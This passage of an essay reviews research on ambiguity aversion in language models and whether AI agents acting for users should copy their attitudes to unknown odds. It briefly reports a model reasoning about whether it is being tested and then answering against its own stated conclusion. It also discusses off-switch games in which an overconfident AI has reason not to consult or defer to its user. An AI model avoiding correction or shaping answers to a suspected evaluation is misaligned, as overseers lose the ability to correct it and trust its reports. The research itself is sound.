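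Ouyang and colleagues then gave five models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, and one each from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families) extra training in harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score lowered its appetite for risk by 2% to 8%. The models remained more cautious even when a prompt told them to enjoy taking risks. Because the researchers compared the same models before and after training, this is better evidence of a causal effect than a comparison of different models would be.

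None of the five tasks compares known odds with unknown odds, so the study did not test ambiguity aversion. The training could have made models value every gamble less without widening the gap between how they value an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds. Researchers could check this by asking the same models about both urns before and after the extra training.

Bini and colleagues also found that larger and newer models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences than smaller and older ones. They suggest that training on human feedback may explain this, but did not test it. Larger models also tend to memorise more of their training text, which could produce the same trend.

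### Repeating a famous answer

Ellsberg's urns appear in textbooks, encyclopaedias and a large research literature, much of which reports that people prefer the known urn. A model trained on this text could repeat the usual answer without having any general tendency to avoid unknown odds. The published prompts make the puzzle easy to recognise, because Bini and colleagues kept Ellsberg's urns of 100 balls and Tak and colleagues only halved the number.

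A model's answers may also depend on what it predicts the questioner expects. When Tak and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B whether it preferred $20 or $30, its written reasoning kept returning to whether the user was testing it and which answer the user wanted. The reasoning ended in favour of "indifferent", but the model then chose the $30.

*Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) provides more direct evidence that models copy reports of human behaviour. In one experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B about a fictitious study in which people either avoided or accepted bets with possible losses, then offered the models the same bets. GPT-4o weighed losses about 1.2 times as heavily as gains after reading about cautious people, and 1.07 times after reading about bold ones. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures were 1.74 and about 0.93. The size of the fictitious study,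 43 or 10,583 participants, made almost no difference.

In another experiment, GPT-4o read the abstract of a real paper that reported strong loss aversion and described it as a bias. It then weighed losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains, compared with 1.09 times when it read no paper. The model was instructed to answer using only the information provided, which makes this result less surprising. The experiments tested the effect of text in the prompt, not text in the training data, and none of them involved unknown odds.

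Fame alone does not explain the urn results. Loss aversion is at least as well known as Ellsberg's puzzle, yet GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B always accepted Bini and colleagues' 50-50 bet to win $110 or lose $100, which many people would refuse. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused it 88 times out of 100. Perhaps models imitate people mainly when doing so barely lowers their expected winnings. Refusing the bet gives up $5 on average, whereas choosing either urn gives up nothing if both have even odds. Yechiam and Tarabeih found some support for this explanation using two invented currencies of equal value. When the models read that people preferred one currency, 37.5% followed that preference if it didn't lower their expected winnings, but only 17% did if it halved them.

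GPT-4 does not always imitate people when expected values are equal, however. Bini and colleagues also asked about a choice between a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000 and a sure gain of $5, and about the same choice with losses. The expected values are equal in both, but GPT-4 never gave the pair of answers people usually give.

### How to tell recall from a real attitude

A better test would change the odds so that the usual answer is sometimes wrong. Suppose a model can win 100 by drawing a red ball, and the prompt gives a range for the number of red balls among the unknown urn's 100. The table shows what three kinds of model would choose: one that repeats the usual answer, one that assumes the middle of the range and prefers known odds only in a tie, and one that follows maxmin.

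| Known chance of red | Red balls in the unknown urn | Repeats the usual answer | Known odds only in a tie | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 to 70 | known | known | known |
| 45% | 30 to 70 | known | unknown | known |
| 25% | 30 to 70 | known | unknown | unknown |
| 45% | 48 to 52 | known | unknown | unknown |

The published tests use only questions like the one in the first row, where all three models agree. Asking the same questions about black would show whether the model simply thinks red is unlikely. Researchers could also lower the known chance in small steps to find the model's matching probability, which measures how strong its aversion is. If a model has a real attitude to ambiguity, its matching probability should change with the stated range and stay roughly the same when the wording changes.

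A model might still recognise the puzzle and work out a suitable answer, so researchers should also ask about situations without urns, such as a choice between a courier with a known record and a new one. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) instead replaces numerical chances with words such as "likely" and "doubtful". It first uses lotteries to estimate which number each word stands for. If a model dislikes vague odds, researchers would mistake that dislike for a lower probability at this step. They could avoid the mistake by also asking about the opposite event, because the dislike would make the two estimated probabilities add up to less than 100%.

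The experiment by Kuzmics and colleagues, in which people planned their bets around two draws from an unknown urn, could provide another test. A language model that follows maxmin or the smooth model would never plan to bet on the known urn after one ball of each colour, because following the colour of the first ball is always better. A model that repeats the usual answer would plan that bet, but so did most of the human subjects, so the test could not distinguish a model that recalls the puzzle from one that has learned people's general habit of avoiding unknown odds. To distinguish them, researchers could train two copies of a small model, one of them on text without any discussion of Ellsberg's urns, and compare how the copies choose between couriers as well as between urns.

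## Should an AI acting for people reproduce their ambiguity aversion?

Suppose the chooser with the two urns lets an AI trade for her. She holds a bet on red from the unknown urn and values it at 30, so she would sell it if someone offered 40. An AI that assumed even odds and ignored her aversion would value the bet at 50 and keep it. An AI that has learned her attitude perfectly could do either, so its designers have to decide whether it should act as she would. The answer depends partly on whether it works for her alone or makes the same decision for thousands of people.

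### A proxy or a tool

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to design an AI that makes risky decisions for someone. A *proxy* represents its user, much as a lawyer or personal assistant does, and copies her attitude to risk as closely as it can. An *off-the-shelf tool* is designed to get good results. Its developers either set its attitude to risk or give users a limited range to choose from, as small investors choose between conservative and aggressive portfolios. A proxy for the chooser would sell the bet for 40, while a tool built to maximise average winnings would keep it if its developers assumed even odds.

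Clatterbuck and colleagues describe ambiguity aversion as one kind of risk aversion, but they mainly analyse another kind, in which people care more about avoiding the worst outcomes than about getting the best ones, even when they know the odds. They chose it because they expect it to matter in the decisions people hand to AI and because experimenters have studied it most.

Most of their arguments also apply to ambiguity, except that information can remove ambiguity but not risk. Someone who dislikes betting on a coin will still dislike it after learning that the coin is fair, but the chooser's value for the red bet rises from 30 to 50 once she sees 50 red balls in the urn. An AI can therefore settle some disagreements with an ambiguity-averse user by finding out the odds and showing them to her.

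Developers can also combine the two designs by copying the user's attitude within guardrails, adjusting a default partway towards her attitude, or varying the attitude with the subject and the stakes. Guardrails would let an AI copy a preference for the known urn in Ellsberg's bets but not in Jabarian's, where the known urn is never the better choice. Developers who set no attitude may still get a cautious AI, since most of the language models researchers have tested choose the known urn nearly every time.

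### What the user gains and loses

A proxy gives its user more control, and she can predict what it will do by asking herself what she would do. Clatterbuck and colleagues add that a user can share responsibility for decisions she recognises as her own, but may disown those much bolder or more cautious than hers. Overriding her attitude to ambiguity for her own good is also paternalistic.

The case for copying the chooser's ambiguity aversion is stronger if she cares about the odds themselves. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a cautious person whose financial adviser has gambled with her retirement savings and won. She has lost nothing if her caution was only a means of getting money, but if she minds people taking risks with her savings, the adviser has done something bad for her even though she is richer. The same question arises if an AI turns down an offer of 40 for the chooser's red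 bet and the bet then wins 100.

The case for correcting her is that her aversion may be a mistake that costs her money. If the chance of red is really one half, she loses 10 on average each time she sells at 40. Clatterbuck and colleagues make a similar point about savers who always choose the safe investment. They reproduce a hypothetical comparison from the broker Charles Schwab, in which $10,000 invested from 1970 to 2014 grew to $389,519 in a conservative portfolio and $892,028 in an aggressive one, though the aggressive portfolio's largest loss was 44.4%, against 14% for the conservative one. They also point out that doctors do not have to order every test an anxious patient wants.

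An AI that copied ambiguity aversion would lose little for most people. The median Dutch participant values an even but unknown chance of winning 100 at about 47, so an AI that copied this attitude would lose at most 3 per bet on average. For a participant at the lower quartile, it would lose at most 13.

A designer who does not know whether the chooser's aversion is a mistake can compare the two ways the AI could go wrong. If the aversion is a mistake, the bet is worth 50 to her, and an AI that copies her sells it for too little. If it is a preference, the bet is worth 30 to her, and an AI that corrects her keeps a bet she would rather have sold.

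| Offer for the bet | Loss from copying a mistake | Loss from correcting a genuine preference |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18 | 2 |
| 40 | 10 | 10 |
| 48 | 2 | 18 |

At an offer of 48, the designer should copy her unless her aversion is at least 90% likely to be a mistake. At 32, the designer should copy her only if a mistake is less than 10% likely. The evidence on single bets favours treating the aversion as her own preference rather than a mistake, which supports copying her at offers of 40 and above but not at 32. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to override her would reject this comparison and copy her at every offer.

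An AI that accurately copies a user's choices one at a time can still leave her worse off. Suppose she holds one bet on red and one on black from the same draw, and the AI can sell each for 40. She would sell either bet if it were her only one, so the AI sells both and collects 80. Together, the bets were certain to pay 100. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a similar conflict for an adviser whose client is cautious about each investment and also about her total savings at retirement. In the urn example, applying her ambiguity aversion to her combined holdings clearly resolves the conflict.

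Copying the user's decision rule could also make an AI less willing to learn. The statistician I. J. Good proved that an expected-utility maximiser never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, explains that the theorem fails for agents with imprecise probabilities, such as a maxmin chooser, who may pay not to hear some news. Molinari argues that rational agents of this kind still defer to their better-informed selves. The problem would be more serious in an AI that avoided asking its user questions for this reason. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, says that one reason an AI might not defer to people is that it might not value learning. Designers can reduce this danger by applying the copied aversion only to the user's bets, not to the AI's decisions about when to consult her.

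### When the AI knows the odds and the user does not

Suppose the AI has counted the balls in the unknown urn and found 50 of each colour, but the chooser has not seen them. Only she faces ambiguity. The AI could copy her choice and sell the bet for 40, or it could apply her rule to its own information. That information leaves only one prior, a 0.5 chance of red, so under her rule the bet is worth 50 and the AI keeps it.

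The AI seems more faithful to her if it applies her rule to its better information, since she dislikes the bet only because she lacks that information. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss aligning AI with *informed preferences*, meaning what a person would prefer if she knew more, and consider this a partial solution for people whose preferences change as they learn. It works well here, since her value for the bet would rise to 50 if she saw the balls.

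She would also have good reason to agree to this in advance. Suppose the AI will count the balls and then bet on the more common colour for her. Its chance of winning is 50% if the colours are evenly split and up to 70% if they are not. By her own maxmin rule, this arrangement is worth 50 to her, while choosing a colour herself is worth 30. An AI that counted the balls but still acted on her old range of 0.3 to 0.7 would not be using what it had learned.

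The simplest course is for the AI to tell her the odds. If she believes it, they no longer disagree. If there are too many decisions to explain each one, she can approve the rule beforehand. But she may have reason not to believe an AI whose developer earns a commission on every bet.

The AI may also know less than its designers suppose. If it has seen only 12 draws from the urn, with replacement, and six were red, its best estimate of the chance of red is 0.5. But if the chance were 0.3, six reds would still come up about 8% of the time, compared with 23% if it were 0.5. So the AI faces ambiguity too, and cannot justify overriding her by claiming to know the odds.

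### Users with no settled preference

Copying a user's attitude to ambiguity assumes that the user has one. But someone with an incomplete ranking of options, as Isaac Levi described, might have no answer when asked to choose between a bet on red and a sure 45.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study assistants for people with incomplete preferences. They represent such a person with several utility functions over her options. On one of their definitions, one option is better for her than another only if no function ranks it lower and at least one ranks it higher. The urn fits this framework if each prior gives one utility function. The bet on red is then worth 30 under one prior and 70 under the other, so neither it nor a sure 45 is better.

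Benavoli and colleagues assume that, when forced to choose, she averages the functions with weights that vary from one occasion to the next. Suppose her weight on the 0.3 prior averages one half, with a standard deviation of 0.2. She takes the bet whenever that weight is below 0.625, which is about 73% of the time. She always takes a known even chance of 100 over a sure 45, because that chance is worth 50 under both priors. A learner that sees only her choices will conclude that she makes random mistakes about the unknown urn, although she never chooses an option that is worse under both priors.

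That conclusion can affect whether an AI lets her overrule it. Benavoli and colleagues analyse a game in which an AI has a proposal and can carry it out, drop it, or ask the user, who can accept it or switch the AI off. The AI's only aim is to maximise her utility, and asking costs nothing. They proved that:

- if the AI is uncertain what she wants and she makes no mistakes, asking is always the best action.
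- if the AI has no uncertainty about what she wants and she sometimes makes mistakes, asking is never the best action, because she might reject a good proposal.

When a rational person is forced to compare options she cannot rank, she looks prone to mistakes, which gives an overconfident AI a reason not to ask her. Benavoli and colleagues show that this problem disappears if she can answer that the options are incomparable. Asking her is then never worse than acting alone, as long as she makes no real mistakes. They argue that the usual way of training language models is flawed from the start, because developers make raters pick one of two answers even when they cannot rank them.

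Letting people leave options unranked has a practical drawback, because the AI would have to ask the chooser about every offer between 30 and 70, which covers most of the offers she is likely to get. She would soon want to give the AI a rule for these cases, and maxmin is one such rule. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that their guarantees can fail if the AI and the user have different beliefs, and they leave this problem to future work. For example, an AI that has counted 50 red balls might treat her wish to sell at 40 as a mistake, when she just hasn't seen the count.

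Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that preferences are a poor target for alignment. People form preferences from their values and reasons, and change them as they learn, reflect and move between contexts. They conclude that a general-purpose AI should meet the standards of a good assistant. It should admit uncertainty about what the user wants, not assume that her preferences in one setting apply in another, and help her with hard choices without pretending to know the best answer. It would not infer from the user's bets on urns that she would refuse a medical treatment with unknown odds.

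This is good guidance on when to ask and what to explain. But an assistant that cannot reach its user must still choose a price at which to sell her bet, and her past choices are the best available evidence for that price. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learned preferences can guide an AI in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, and selling a bet on an urn seems narrow enough to qualify.

### One system serving many users

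When many people use the same AI, its designers can judge each decision separately or all of them together. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, calls the question of whom an AI decides for the *moral proxy problem*. The AI could act for the individual who would otherwise have made the decision, such as a car's owner, or for someone who controls many such decisions at once, such as a designer or regulator.

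Thoma shows that the answer affects how much risk the AI should take. Suppose a rescue centre can send its team either to an accident where it will certainly save one person or to one where it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the safe option, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. Now suppose a designer must decide 100 such cases at once, with independent outcomes. Always taking the safe option saves 100 people. Always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, and the chance of saving fewer than 100 is below 0.5%. From the designer's position, the safe option looks unreasonably cautious.

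The individual and the designer face different decisions, so their choices don't contradict each other. Thoma gives reasons for adopting each perspective. Individuals reasonably disagree about risk, and a company or government that imposes one attitude on all of them takes over a choice they used to make for themselves. Users also live with the results of particular decisions and may feel responsible for them. But designers settle thousands of cases at once, and if they copy cautious users, more people will almost certainly die. Sharing the responsibility does not solve the problem, because designers could fairly object to being blamed for the total number of deaths caused by copying users' caution, and users could object to being blamed for gambles they would never have taken.

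Thoma assumes that the AI knows the probabilities and that the cases are independent. Neither assumption holds when people bet on the same unknown urn.

### Pooling bets on the unknown urn

Suppose 1,000 users share the chooser's attitude, and each has bet on the same draw from the unknown urn. Half have bet on red and half on black, and a winning bet pays 100. Whichever colour is drawn, 500 users win, so the group receives 50,000, an average of 50 per user, even though each user values her own bet at 30.

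If someone offers 40 for every bet, an AI that judges the bets one at a time will sell them all and collect 40,000, while an AI that judges them together will keep them and collect 50,000. Keeping the bets is certain to do better on a single draw, because every loss on one colour comes with a win on the other. In Thoma's rescue example, the gamble almost certainly does better, but only over many cases.

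The advantage disappears if all 1,000 users bet on red. The group then receives either 100,000 or nothing, and the chance of winning could still be as low as 0.3. The pool is worth 30 a head under maxmin, the same as a single bet. Between these extremes, its value depends on how evenly the bets divide:

| Bets on red | Bets on black | Payment per head if red | Payment per head if black | Maxmin value per head |
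|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 600 | 400 | 60 | 40 | 46 |
| 750 | 250 | 75 | 25 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |

At an offer of 40, an AI that applied the users' own ambiguity aversion to the whole pool would keep the bets as long as fewer than 750 were on the same colour. If it also placed the bets, it could split them evenly between the colours without making anyone worse off, since these users do not mind which colour they bet on.

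Who receives the money also matters. If the users share the pool equally, each gets 50 for certain, more than the 40 she would get by selling. A proxy for any one of them would therefore join the pool. If each user keeps her own winnings, 500 people get 100 and the rest get nothing. The average is still 50, but before the draw each user values her bet at only 30. A designer who looks at the average would keep the bets, while every user would rather sell hers for 40.

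The system could remove this conflict without sharing the winnings by holding 500 tickets on each colour and dealing them out at random after the draw. This would give each user a known even chance of winning, which she values at 50, just as tossing Raiffa's coin after the draw would.

Repeating a bet removes nearly all the risk but, unlike balancing it, none of the ambiguity. Suppose each of the 1,000 users bets on red in a separate draw from the same urn, and someone replaces the ball each time. If the chance of red is 0.3, about 300 users win, and the group almost certainly gets less than the 40,000 it could have had by selling; if the chance is 0.7, it almost certainly gets more. Thoma's argument can therefore justify a designer in being neutral to risk, but not to ambiguity. The same problem would arise if thousands of cars relied on a sensor whose failure rate nobody knew.

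If a different person fills each user's urn, the two leading models give different values, as they do for two urns. An equal share of the pool is still worth 30 under maxmin, but almost 50 to the smooth chooser with k = 0.05.

### Can a system combine different attitudes?

A designer might hope to build one set of preferences that respects everyone's. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 how to do this when the odds are known, and Kurata and Nakamura, in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026), describe his result as the starting point for later work. If every individual and a planner maximise expected utility, and the planner prefers one option to another whenever every individual does, then the planner must rank options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that when the probabilities are subjective, the theorem also requires everyone to have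 the same beliefs.

This result does not hold under ambiguity aversion. In *Representation and aggregation of preferences under uncertainty*, Gajdos, Tallon and Vergnaud (2008) proved, for a wide class of preferences that includes most known models of choice under uncertainty, that a planner can combine individual preferences only if the planner's own preferences are neutral to uncertainty. So no planner can combine the preferences of people with multiple priors, even if they all have the same set of priors.

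The difficulty arises with only two users, Ann and Bob. Ann holds a bet on red and Bob holds a bet on black, on the same draw from the unknown urn. Both have the chooser's attitude to ambiguity, and each can sell their bet for 31.

| | Ann and Bob keep their bets | Ann and Bob sell |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Ann 100, Bob 0: total 100 | 31 each: total 62 |
| Black | Ann 0, Bob 100: total 100 | 31 each: total 62 |
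| Value to each before the draw | 30 | 31 |

Both want to sell, but a planner who adds up their utilities with equal weights, as Harsanyi's theorem allows, finds the result of selling worse whichever ball comes out. The planner must either override their unanimous preference or sell despite ranking it worse. If Ann and Bob can agree to share their winnings, each can have 50 for certain, which both prefer to selling. The conflict remains when they cannot share, for example when the prizes are medical treatments. Gajdos and colleagues also discuss several ways to make it possible again to combine people's preferences.

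Differences in belief also make it hard to respect everyone's preferences. Earlier theorems showed that if expected-utility maximisers disagree about probabilities, a planner who respects every unanimous preference has to follow one person and ignore the rest. Allowing people a range of beliefs does not solve the problem in general. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves an impossibility for a broad class of ambiguity-sensitive preferences whenever one person's most plausible belief differs even slightly from the others'.

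Theorists have made more progress by requiring the planner to respect only some kinds of agreement. *Utilitarian Preferences With Multiple Priors* (2016) assumes that the planner follows maxmin, and gives two conditions under which the planner averages people's utilities and considers only weighted averages of their priors. If everyone is sure that the chance of red is one half, so is the planner. But suppose Ann is sure the chance is 0.3 and Bob is sure it is 0.7. If the planner rules out neither belief, its range runs from 0.3 to 0.7, and it values a bet on either colour at 30. A system could therefore behave like the chooser with the two urns even though none of its users is averse to ambiguity.

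*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a limit on the planner's confidence. If no individual finds one option at least as good as another under every prior she considers, the planner cannot either. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of red is between 0.3 and 0.6, Bob thinks it is between 0.4 and 0.7, and both have linear utility. Neither finds a bet on red at least as good as a sure 45 under every prior, so the planner cannot. Applying the condition to every possible price shows that the planner's range must include everything from 0.4 to 0.6.

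A planner could also leave some options unranked. *Harsanyi's aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2014) extends the theorem to this case by giving society a set of utility functions instead of one. But an AI that must act still needs a way to choose among the options it cannot rank.

Current practice is much cruder. Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many raters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite work showing that this is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its position in every voter's ranking. If raters differ in how they treat unknown odds, the model will reflect a mixture of their attitudes that nobody chose.

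### Choosing for someone whose attitude is unknown

An AI often knows nothing about a new user's attitude to risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that when we don't know someone's attitude, we should adopt the most risk-averse one that is still reasonable. Thoma finds this principle attractive for an AI that acts for individuals, because it makes the AI err on the side of safety when choosing for someone else.

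Applied to ambiguity, Buchak's principle would suit only a minority. Suppose the AI treats everyone like the averse group in the Dutch panel, who make up 27% of the sample and value an event they think 50% likely like a known 35% chance. It would then accept 40 for a bet on such an event with a prize of 100. If utility is linear, each averse user gains 5 from the sale, while a typical near-neutral user loses 10 and a typical ambiguity-seeking user loses 15. The principle is more persuasive when a bad result would seriously harm someone than when it would cost her a few euros. For small sums, a better default would start near the average attitude and change as the AI learned how the user answered questions about known and unknown odds.

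Experiments on choosing for others can test whether people want a cautious delegate. A useful experiment would ask each participant which urn she prefers for herself, which she would choose for a stranger who receives the prize, and which she would want a stranger to choose for her. If people choose the urn with known odds more often for strangers than they want strangers to choose it for them, part of the caution may come from fear of blame, since a loss at unknown odds is harder to defend. An AI trained on such choices would learn caution that protects the chooser but leaves the recipient worse off. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that a reckless AI exposes its developers to legal claims and damage to their reputation, so developers may also prefer a more cautious default than their users would choose.
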